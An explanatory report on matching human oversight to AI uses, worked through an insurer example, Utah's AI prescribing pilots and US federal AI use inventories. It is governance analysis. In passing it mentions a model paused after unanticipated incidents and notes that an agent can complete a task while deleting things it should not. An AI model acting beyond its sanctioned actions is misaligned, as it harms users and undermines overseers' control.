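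Managers spend two hours a day approving 30 meeting summaries at four minutes each. Indexing ranks first on hours alone. It also ranks first on delay, because a claims handler can't find a letter until the clerk has approved its label, whereas hardly anyone is waiting for the summaries. If project teams couldn't start work until a summary arrived, the order might change.

The right level for the summaries also depends on who reads them. Pun points out that an internal meeting summary and a legal disclosure to customers may use the same technology but carry very different risks. If a manager starts sending summaries to customers as a record of what the insurer has promised, that is a new use, and level 0 would probably be too low.

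The insurer should list the excesses separately from the shortfalls. Saving an hour of clerical time is worthwhile, but it shouldn't lower the rank of a use that wrongly refuses people's claims.

### Treating "unknown" as a finding

The eighth use came with an update to the insurer's claims software. The vendor describes the feature as AI-assisted, but nobody at the insurer knows whether it only sorts the queue or also fills in settlement amounts that handlers accept without thinking. The average of +0.14 leaves this use out. Both of its levels could be anywhere from 0 to 3, so its gap could range from −3 to +3, and the average for all eight uses from −0.25 to +0.50.

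People who use a tool every day may still give too little information to score it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, includes a questionnaire in which 32 of 33 respondents said that their AI agent could take at least one kind of action, such as editing files or running commands. Those answers don't show how often the agents acted without approval. A note describing a recurring automated workflow also didn't consistently specify what the AI did, where it needed approval or how a person intervened. If staff can't say where approval happens, an assessor has no sound basis for entering a score of 2.

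An unknown use needs a place in the ranking, an owner and a deadline for finding out what the feature does. Until then, the insurer can rank it by the worst thing the feature could do with the access it has. This feature belongs near the top because claims software can change what customers receive, whereas an unexplained feature in the canteen's menu software could wait.

### Gaps that a single score misses

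A use can have the right score and still be underprotected because the review happens at the wrong point. Suppose the insurer's underwriting software turns away applicants it rates as too risky and passes the rest to an underwriter. She approves every score that reaches her, so the entry is recorded as 2 against 2, but no one reviews the applicants the software refused. The physiotherapy tool described earlier has a similar fault, because nobody checks the model that writes the risk report.

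UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, explains that a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while that person can still change it. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they miss some decisions. By this standard, an appeal comes too late to count as review, although it may still correct a wrong decision.

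A score of 2 also assumes that the reviewer can act. According to Gaube and colleagues, this takes permission, skill, a willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the task. Suppose the insurer raised the score for its fraud flags to 2 by requiring a handler and an investigator to sign off every freeze, but only the finance department could reject one. The table would no longer show a gap, but neither reviewer could prevent a wrong freeze. Each might also assume that the other had examined the evidence. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk of diffused responsibility in a hiring case with two formally designated overseers.

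To catch such faults, the insurer could add two yes-or-no questions beside each score: does the review come before every harmful outcome takes effect, and can the reviewer change the result? If a use needs human approval and either answer is no, the insurer should treat it as underprotected regardless of the result of the subtraction.

Several minor uses can also combine into a serious decision that no single entry describes. Suppose the denial software accepts only letters labelled "repair estimate" as evidence of damage. The indexing tool mislabels an estimate, the fraud software raises its score because the evidence is missing, and the denial software proposes refusing the claim. The handler then opens a file in which the missing evidence, the fraud score and the proposed refusal all count against the claim. If a claim passes through five steps that are each right 98% of the time, and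 the errors are independent, almost 10% of claims will contain at least one error. The claims agent imagined by Datos Insights is an extreme case because it handles every step from the loss notice to the payment with no human involvement.

This changes the verdict on document indexing. Its appropriate level was 0 because staff used the labels only to search for letters. If denials depend on some of the labels, a customer can lose a car because of a mistake, and part of the clerk's work is worth keeping. Each inventory entry should therefore list the other uses that rely on its output. The insurer could then split the indexing entry in two and count as overprotected only the letters that play no part in a decision.

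### When raters disagree

The appropriate level for fraud flags, set here at 2, is open to dispute. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that fraud detection may work acceptably with a human on the loop. In their example of that mode, software processes routine reports of side effects in clinical trials and passes the ones it can't handle to a person, which corresponds to level 1 on the four-step scale. The ICO draft supports a stricter view. Its examples of decisions that can be significant include automatically freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud, because this affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects.

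If the insurer lowers the appropriate level to 1, one shortfall disappears from the table, but nothing changes for the customers whose claims the software freezes. The table then has two underprotected uses and three that match, small payments move from third place to second, and the average rises to +0.29.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for two kinds of flag. A flag that only adds a claim to an investigator's list has little effect on the customer, so a rating of 1 is enough. The insurer's flags freeze the claim, which is closer to the ICO's example, so 2 is the better rating. The guidance doesn't require the insurer to choose 2, though. UK firms can make many significant decisions without human involvement if they provide the safeguards the law requires. A freeze also matters more to someone who needs the money for rent than to someone waiting for a new bumper. The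 ICO advises firms to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they are confident they can tell such people apart.

A dispute like this is easy to miss when one person does all the scoring. Ivey Business School asks leaders to complete its diagnostic individually before comparing answers, and treats significant variation as a governance signal in itself. The insurer could ask its head of claims and a compliance officer to rate every use from the same logs without conferring. They should set the appropriate levels before they see the actual ones, so existing practice doesn't sway them.

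They need to discuss each difference separately, even if they agree on six of the seven appropriate levels (86%), because the one disagreement determines whether fraud flags are on the list of shortfalls at all. Averaging their answers to 1.5 would give a level that doesn't exist. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a flag freezes the claim, they can check the logs. If they agree on the facts but one of them considers a two-week freeze tolerable, someone with authority over the claims process has to decide and record the reason. Until then, the insurer should show the ranking both ways.

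Two raters can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they do similar jobs. Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that detailed answers needed people who knew the work, people who knew the technology and people who knew AI governance and ethics. At the insurer, the head of claims and the compliance officer might both give document indexing a 0 if no engineer has told them that the denial software relies on the labels.

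## Closing the gaps in both directions

The best remedies for a shortfall tend to be slow. Hiring and training claims handlers can take months, and in the meantime the insurer wrongly denies about 36 claims a day. It should therefore start with a quick measure that limits the harm, then replace it with a better one.

### Quick remedies

Suspending the AI is the quickest remedy, but the insurer first has to decide what happens to the work. Its two handlers can properly check 180 files a day. If the insurer switched off the denial software and left them all 1,200 daily files, the backlog would grow by about 1,000 a day, delaying customers with valid claims too. Small payments are easier to suspend. If the insurer stops them only overnight, a customer is paid at nine in the morning instead of at midnight, and a fault can no longer trigger payments for twelve hours before anyone notices.

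An organisation can also suspend only the use that has gone wrong. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor. AI developers also suspend their own systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal use of a model after incidents it had not anticipated in its tests, and restored limited access after adding more monitoring.

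The next option is to narrow what the AI may do. The insurer could cut the limit on automatic payments from $1,000 to $200. It could also stop the fraud software from freezing claims and let it only add them to an investigator's list. This second change would lower the appropriate level to 1, which the use already meets. A waiver or a new risk category would close the gap in the records but not in practice.

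Utah is running a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. After the state's medical licensing board objected, Utah kept the pilot but narrowed it by dropping two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

A third option is to require proper approval for the worst cases. The insurer's handlers already spend four minutes on each of the 135 denials that the software marks as doubtful, but the doubtful cases aren't necessarily the most harmful. Suppose 200 of the other 1,065 involve a car that the customer can no longer drive. Reading those 200 properly would take another 13 hours and 20 minutes a day and require three more handlers. Reading all 1,065 would take twelve more. The insurer could probably borrow three people from another team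 within a week or two. This would narrow the gap, but the remaining 865 denials would still go out almost unread.

### When more reviewers don't help

Twelve more handlers would give every file its four minutes. Whether they would stop the wrong denials depends on why the present handlers miss them. If the cause is lack of time, longer reviews should raise the 40% detection rate. Before hiring anyone, the insurer can test this by giving a few handlers more time and planting errors in their files.

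If the cause is something else, adding people may help very little. Suppose the insurer has two handlers read each file, and each catches 40% of errors. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 64%, and about 22 of the day's 60 errors get through instead of 36. But if both miss the same errors because the photographs aren't in the file, 36 still get through. A second reader also raises more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct denials, the pair will reject almost 10%.

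Gaube and colleagues describe other problems that hiring doesn't solve. People are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and productivity targets can give them an incentive to accept outputs quickly. New handlers with the same daily target would also have that incentive.

Sometimes an AI system produces too many outputs for people to review each one. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes software at the Nasdaq stock exchange that looks for market manipulation and can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts a second. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alert, keeping up with a surge of even 100 a second would take 30,000 analysts. According to the article, teams of specialists assess each alert, but surges can overwhelm them.

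In such cases the organisation has to redesign the task. Lanzolla and colleagues studied a global bank whose fraud software made technically sound predictions that staff mishandled. Some alerts went to the wrong team or to two teams at once, and others went unresolved because nobody was responsible for the next step. Customer-service staff occasionally contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet validated. Adding analysts would not have fixed these problems.

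The bank mapped the workflow step by step and reassigned responsibility at each decision. Fraud analysts gained clearer authority to close weak alerts, fraud operations concentrated on escalating confirmed cases, and customer service became involved only after the fraud review. According to the article, these changes reduced delays and overload, but it gives no figures, so it's hard to tell by how much.

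The insurer could redesign its denials in a similar way. The software would gather the photographs and the repair estimate, and the handler would record whether they show the damage before seeing the software's proposal. That would make the use human-led instead of human-approved. Each file would take longer, and the handler might not catch more errors, so the insurer should test the change by planting errors in some files. If no version of the task passes the test, the software shouldn't propose denials at all.

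### Reversible outcomes and appeals

Some harm becomes tolerable if the organisation can undo it in time. The insurer could hold each automatic payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel mistaken ones. It could also release part of a frozen claim at once, enough for a hire car, while an investigator looks at the rest. These changes take longer than changing a setting because they involve payment systems and contracts. They also work only if staff review what is held, which for automatic payments means within the 24 hours.

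Appeals usually take the longest to have any effect. A customer has to receive the decision, realise that it's wrong and find the time to challenge it. If a fifth of the 36 customers wrongly denied each day appealed and won, about 29 would still go without their money.

An appeals process works better if it doesn't depend entirely on the person harmed. In the Utah pilot, pharmacists as well as patients can ask for a physician to review a renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). A pharmacist may recognise a bad prescription that looks normal to the patient. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients whom the software turns down can get a free video consultation with a doctor. The insurer could likewise let repair garages contest a denial, since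 they have seen the damage.

### Relaxing oversight in stages

An overprotected use wastes time but isn't hurting anyone, so the insurer can afford to relax its oversight slowly and collect evidence as it goes. For the letter labels that play no part in a decision, it could use three stages:

1. The clerk checks every label and records the serious errors.
2. He checks the labels about which the software is least confident, plus a random sample of the rest.
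3. He checks a random sample only.

A serious error here might be a label that hides a letter with a legal deadline, whereas a label that only makes somebody search for five minutes is not serious.

Utah's pilot has a similar plan with higher stakes. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews every renewal soon after the software issues it. In phase three, physicians review a random sample. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, puts that sample at about 10%. In every phase, the software has to pass complicated cases to a physician.

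In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still checking every renewal. It wrote in a letter that the pilot must show consistent safety before moving to phase two, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department didn't specify in the letter what error rate would count as safe or what rate would send the pilot back a phase.

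The early results show why the definition matters. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A missing test may be a formality or may hide a dangerous interaction, so the 9% figure alone doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports that no disagreement up to then had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", but Doctronic supplied those ratings. The five-month figures also came from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription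 refill pilot program in Utah* points out, and the state has started an independent review.

The software also referred 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals overcautious. A pilot that recorded only errors would miss this evidence of excess oversight. The state was in no hurry to reduce the excess, which seems right for a system that had been running for five months.

Utah has since approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then checks at least 10% once a month. The number of patients is a poor reason by itself to reduce oversight, since the first 100 could include ten bad prescriptions. Two other companies in the state's programme need written approval from regulators before they reduce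 oversight, which at least gives someone a chance to read the results first.

### How much a clean sample proves

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 300 sampled cases are all clean, the rate of problems is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that a true rate of 1% or more would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

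| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate, among 1,200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 35 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

If the clerk checks 60 labels a day at 20 seconds each, the work takes him 20 minutes a day. He reaches 300 labels in five working days and 3,000 in fifty. Whether 300 is enough depends on the harm the errors do, since twelve misfiled letters a day may be tolerable but twelve wrong denials would not be.

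By this measure, many pre-launch tests are small. Lanzolla and colleagues describe risk teams that ran a lending model on 100 existing client files and had relationship managers compare its recommendations with their own. The bank approved the model once agreement was acceptable and staff understood the disagreements, and it kept sampling after launch. Studying the disagreements is a good way to learn how a model fails. But even if all 100 files were free of serious errors, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 3%, and new clients may not resemble existing ones.

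Sources disagree about whether phase one of Utah's pilot covers the first 250 renewals in each drug class (Axios and Dinsmore) or the first 250 patients in the whole pilot (Healthesystems). If 250 renewals in one class are all without errors, the error rate for that class is probably below 1.2%. If the 250 are spread across all classes, a class with only ten renewals, all without errors, could still have an error rate as high as 26%. The pilot has also moved slowly. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the broadcaster KUER. The pilot covers about 190 medicines, so the AI completed about three requests per medicine on average.

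The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every serious error he sees. If he catches only 40% of them, 300 apparently clean cases provide about as much evidence as 120 cases checked without misses, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 2.5%. The insurer therefore needs to plant errors and measure how many he catches before it can interpret a clean sample.

A sample is reliable evidence only about the cases and the model it came from. Suppose the vendor replaces the model after the clerk's third day of sampling. By the end of the week he has 300 clean labels, but 180 of them came from the old model and aren't reliable evidence about the new one. Only 120 came from the new model, so its error rate could again be as high as 2.5%.

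Changes in the letters cause the same problem. If 2% of letters are handwritten, a random sample of 300 contains about six. Even if the clerk finds no serious errors in those six, the serious error rate for handwritten letters could be as high as 39%. This hardly matters while they are rare, but if the insurer buys a company whose older customers write by hand, the original sample no longer applies. The sampled letters also have to be independent. Three hundred letters from one garage that uses a single template are closer to one test than to 300.

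The insurer should therefore keep sampling at the third stage. It should also decide in advance what would send it back to the second, because managers who have already given the clerk other work will be tempted to explain errors away. The rule might be to go back after two serious errors in a batch of 300. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, a batch has about a 4% chance of triggering the rule by chance. If the rate has risen to 2%, the probability is about 98%. A single error that costs a customer money could also be a trigger.

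Going back requires someone who can still do the work. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, partly because they get less practice. Sixty labels a day may keep the clerk in practice, but a physician who reviews a handful of renewals a month could lose more expertise.

### When users relax oversight themselves

Staff may also relax oversight on their own, without stages or a trigger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

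Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from start to stop. Anthropic attributes the increase to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the difference less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

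Neither reading shows that experienced users have found the right level of oversight. Anthropic counted interventions, not the harmful actions that users missed. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations for the trend. New users start with approvals switched on, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a default they never wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

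The nearest thing to evidence about results comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can finish a task and still delete something it shouldn't have.

The approvals that users gave up may have had little value. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval requests and that many stop paying close attention. Anthropic argues from its study that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, but its argument is plausible for programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. The insurer has no similar way to check whether a denial was fair. If its handlers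 began approving denials in bulk after six months, the logs would show the same growing trust, and only a test with planted errors could show whether that trust was justified.

### Does uniform review make risky projects less safe?

Excessive oversight might do harm beyond wasting time. BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI governance, argued in 2026 that when a company reviews every proposed use the same way, low-risk requests take attention from the risky ones. It also argued that frustrated teams bypass the process, which creates shadow AI.

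BCG instead suggests sorting proposals into four tiers by risk, novelty and whether the company already has suitable safeguards. Common low-risk uses go ahead within hours without waiting for approval, though the company still lists them in its inventory. BCG thinks this tier could cover at least 75% of requests. Familiar uses with somewhat higher risk, up to 20% of requests, get a quick review within days. Specialists fully review another 5% to 15%, and the company prohibits the rest.

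To illustrate the first claim, suppose a review team has 200 hours a month for 100 proposals. If the team reviews them all equally, each gets two hours. If 75 need no review and 20 need three hours each, the team can spend 28 hours on each of the other five.

BCG gives no data for either claim, and the independent evidence is patchy. He et al. found that careful review didn't grow with the workload, which supports the idea that attention is limited but doesn't show that trivial changes displaced dangerous ones. The claim about unapproved tools has less support. When GAO found contracted AI missing from the IRS inventory, the responsible officials hadn't known the process covered it, so a faster queue would not have made them report it. A company could test BCG's second claim by measuring waiting times and unapproved use before and after it opens a fast lane.

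The fast lane also needs checking. BCG relies on the sponsoring team's answers to a short questionnaire, and a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its tool as harmless. BCG's example of a low-risk use is an assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails for the organiser to send. If the organiser later lets the assistant send the emails, the original answers no longer describe it. The company could audit a random sample of fast-lane projects, using the same arithmetic as for letter labels.

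### When to reopen an entry

If a change makes the evidence behind a use case's oversight level outdated, its owner has to update the inventory entry and know which evidence to replace.

| What has changed | What is now out of date | What the insurer should do first |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its error rate, its confidence threshold and every clean sample | Go back one stage and start the sample again from zero |
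| The data or the kind of case | The error rate for the new cases | Sample the new cases separately |
| The AI's permissions | The worst loss it could cause | Set the appropriate level again before granting the access |
| The volume | The time per review and probably the detection rate | Recalculate the hours that proper review needs |
| An incident | Any estimate that the incident contradicts | Suspend or narrow the use and look for similar errors |

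After an organisation accepts a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny applied at the start. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised this problem in a commentary on the Utah pilot that TechTarget summarises. If a vendor changes a model without telling the insurer, the insurer should treat that as an incident.

An organisation should reopen the entry after an incident, even when nobody suffered a loss. If a clerk notices a $900 payment to the wrong garage an hour before it leaves, the customer is unharmed, but the insurer has learned that its software makes this mistake and that the clerk caught it by luck. The insurer should also check other uses that rely on the same model.

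Gradual changes may never set off an alarm. If claims grow by 5% a month, no single month stands out, but the volume doubles in just over fourteen months. The insurer should compare each figure with its value when it last set the oversight level, and give every entry a date on which that level expires unless somebody has confirmed it.

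## What happened when the US government tried it

The US government has tried a simpler version of this procedure on a large scale. Each year most federal agencies list their AI uses and identify those that could do serious harm. They check whether these uses have the required minimum safeguards, and must stop any that don't.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, by OMB director Vought (2025), sets the current rules. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, March 2024). M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026.

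### The high-impact test

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment;
- access to critical government services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
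- strategic assets, including classified information.

The memo also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. If an official decides that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, they must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision.

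A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer. But a footnote allows for AI that contributes to a decision without being a principal basis for it. Suppose software scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and an officer decides whether to stop the payments. The score may not be a principal basis if she reads the documents, interviews the claimant and treats the score as one clue among several, but it almost certainly is if she has 36 seconds per file and stops payment on every claim the software flags.

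A policy manual could describe both situations in the same words. The classification therefore depends on actual oversight, which the federal inventory form doesn't record.

### How much the test changed

Published accounts disagree about what M-25-21 changed. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the 2024 rules covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while M-25-21 covers only uses that are "the principal basis" for them. In *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin finds the phrase "a principal basis" in both the 2024 rules and M-25-21.

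The two accounts describe different parts of M-24-10. Its definitions of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI already used "a principal basis", as Langevin writes. The phrase Brookings quotes, "control or significantly influence", comes from the lists of uses that agencies had to presume fell into these categories. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, kept the "principal basis" test in the definition, and also used that test in the list in place of "control or significantly influence".

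Losing the presumption matters because it settled doubtful cases. In 2024, if the fraud score significantly influenced the officer's decisions, the use counted as rights-impacting unless the agency's chief AI officer decided otherwise. The chief AI officer could not delegate that decision, had to base it on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Read literally, the 2025 list covers the score only after somebody has concluded that it is a principal basis for the decisions, which is usually the point in dispute.

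Agencies seem to apply the presumption of high impact more widely than that. In the 2025 inventory, they listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But a less senior official can now decide that a use is not high-impact, and the chief AI officer has to send that decision to OMB only on request.

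Brookings' wording also makes the new test sound narrower than it is. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so the agency can't dismiss the fraud score just because the officer also read the file.

The list itself is shorter and no longer names election systems, software that detects emotions, student monitoring, child custody recommendations, or decisions about who is subject to a financial audit. The IRS tool described earlier, which helps to select tax returns for audit, comes close to the last of these. Such uses can still be high-impact under the definition, but an official has to justify that classification without the presumption.

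### What agencies have to do

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, and the nine risk questions on the inventory form largely follow them. The practice on human oversight is vague. It calls for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" without defining "suitable", so an agency could argue that any of the four oversight levels meets it. M-24-10 was more specific and required agencies to identify the decisions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight.

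Some of the older protections are gone. M-24-10 required operator training to address automation bias, which M-25-21 doesn't mention. It also required agencies to notify people when rights-impacting AI led to a decision against them, and to let them choose a human alternative where practicable. Langevin says the impact assessment has moved from a precautionary approach to a trade-off between benefits and risks, which a named official must accept by signing. The signature identifies someone accountable, but it doesn't show that the reviewers catch errors.

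Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no numerical limit on how many people a pilot may affect or how long it may last. M-24-10 had no exemption for pilots in real-world conditions, though it let agencies ask OMB for up to an extra year to comply.

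An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Biden administration's M-24-10 gives the same two grounds in the same words, although Langevin calls the newer standard more permissive. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 agency compliance plans, most of which described a waiver process, but no agency had yet confirmed approving a waiver.

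### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, they had flagged 351 uses (16.5%) as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. More uses therefore needed the minimum practices in 2025, although they made up a smaller share of the inventory.

Brookings reports that the number of federal AI uses grew 69% from 2024 to 2025, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 105%. Both use the same number for 2025, but GovExec compares it with a 2024 total of 1,757. The 69% fits the final 2024 count of 2,133 uses across 41 agencies, given in FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. GovExec doesn't explain its lower total, which may be a count from before every agency had reported. Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, mixes the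 two, giving 2,133 as the earlier total but also writing that the number more than doubled, which would have taken more than 4,266 uses.

The 69% is the better figure, but it still doesn't measure growth in the government's use of AI. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to list research and development uses that it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51%. That figure may also miss some growth, because agencies could now report common commercial tools separately.

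NASA's entries also lower the high-impact share. Only one of them is high-impact, so excluding the agency raises the 2025 share from 12.3% to about 14%. Part of the fall since 2024 therefore comes from a longer list of research projects and doesn't show that agencies became more lenient.

The high-impact uses are concentrated in a few agencies. Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former service members, has 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, the most of any agency, but classed very few as high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising for a department responsible for public health. The low number could reflect what the department uses AI for or how strictly it reads "principal basis", and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

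### What became of the uses flagged in 2024

To see whether agencies had changed their classifications, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the uses agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the designation and 32 lost it. Another eight became high-impact for the first time, including uses in health care billing and diagnosis.

About 85% of the matched uses that agencies had flagged kept their designation, which suggests that most agencies did not use the new memo to remove the designation en masse. But the 207 flagged uses in the comparison are only 59% of the 351 flagged in 2024. The other 144 may have ended or been renamed. Unique identifiers would have shown which, but some agencies had not kept them, and OMB's consolidated list for 2024 left them out.

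The 2025 list has the same problem. Brookings matched 183 of its 445 high-impact uses to earlier entries, so at least 262 are either new or impossible to link to an earlier entry by name. A reader who relies on the consolidated lists can't tell whether agencies have recently changed their risk assessments for most high-impact uses.

The 32 downgraded uses include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the 32 is machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the cases, the agency justified the downgrade by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies could already give that reason under M-24-10, so a looser definition can't fully explain the downgrades. The weaker presumption may have contributed, or officials may have reviewed the uses again and found that the first label was wrong.

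Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an extremely narrow test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She finds it much easier to say whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

Friedler's question is easier to answer, but using it as the test would cover far more uses. A search tool that finds a claimant's old letters is part of the process, for example, but it probably doesn't need an independent review and an appeals procedure. The 2024 approach was a reasonable compromise because it presumed that influential AI was risky and let a senior official make exceptions. The extra work would have been modest, since 110 exceptions across 41 agencies is an average of fewer than three each.

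### Missing information and missing safeguards

More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risk management, according to Brookings. Those uses didn't necessarily lack safeguards, since an agency may have tested a system without recording the test, or recorded it without publishing the result. An entry with one blank field also counts the same in this figure as an entry with nine.

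The VA's inventory shows how much an agency's records can differ from its actual safeguards. Friedler noticed that the department had described its risk management in some detail in 2024 but in less detail in its 2025 inventory. She accepted that it might still be taking the same care, but the missing information made her much less confident. Around the April deadline, the VA completed all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It may have been doing some of this work all along, but the completed fields alone can't show how much was new.

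Completed inventory fields also do not prove that the safeguards work, because an agency can truthfully report that it trains its operators even if they miss most of the AI system's errors.

### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop's April 2026 article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on inquiries to 28 agencies and on their updated inventories. The responses varied widely.

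| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; two other uses had no information about appeals |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and the independent review incomplete |
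| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Reported no terminations; its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had not posted updated inventories |

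The deadline prompted some agencies to act. Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that failed to meet the standards. The rule may also have worked as intended in the VA's four withdrawals, provided that staff stopped using the systems. But an agency could move a use to "pre-deployment" on paper while a clinic kept using it, so an auditor should check the access records.

NASA's entry shows how a detailed inventory lets readers check an agency's claims about its safeguards. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the inventory's fields for independent review and monitoring protocols showed that NASA had finished neither.

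The agencies without updates include some with the most serious uses of AI. Homeland Security officers, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identities against a biometric database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this didn't excuse missing a deadline everyone knew was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. The original deadline, under M-24-10, was 1 December 2024.

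An agency may have safeguards and a well-designed process and still not publish an update on time. According to FedScoop, the Department of Transportation's 2025 compliance plan described a specialist review committee and a mandatory system for tracking high-impact uses, waivers and plans to reduce risk. The department should have had the information it needed, yet it was among the agencies without a public update in April.

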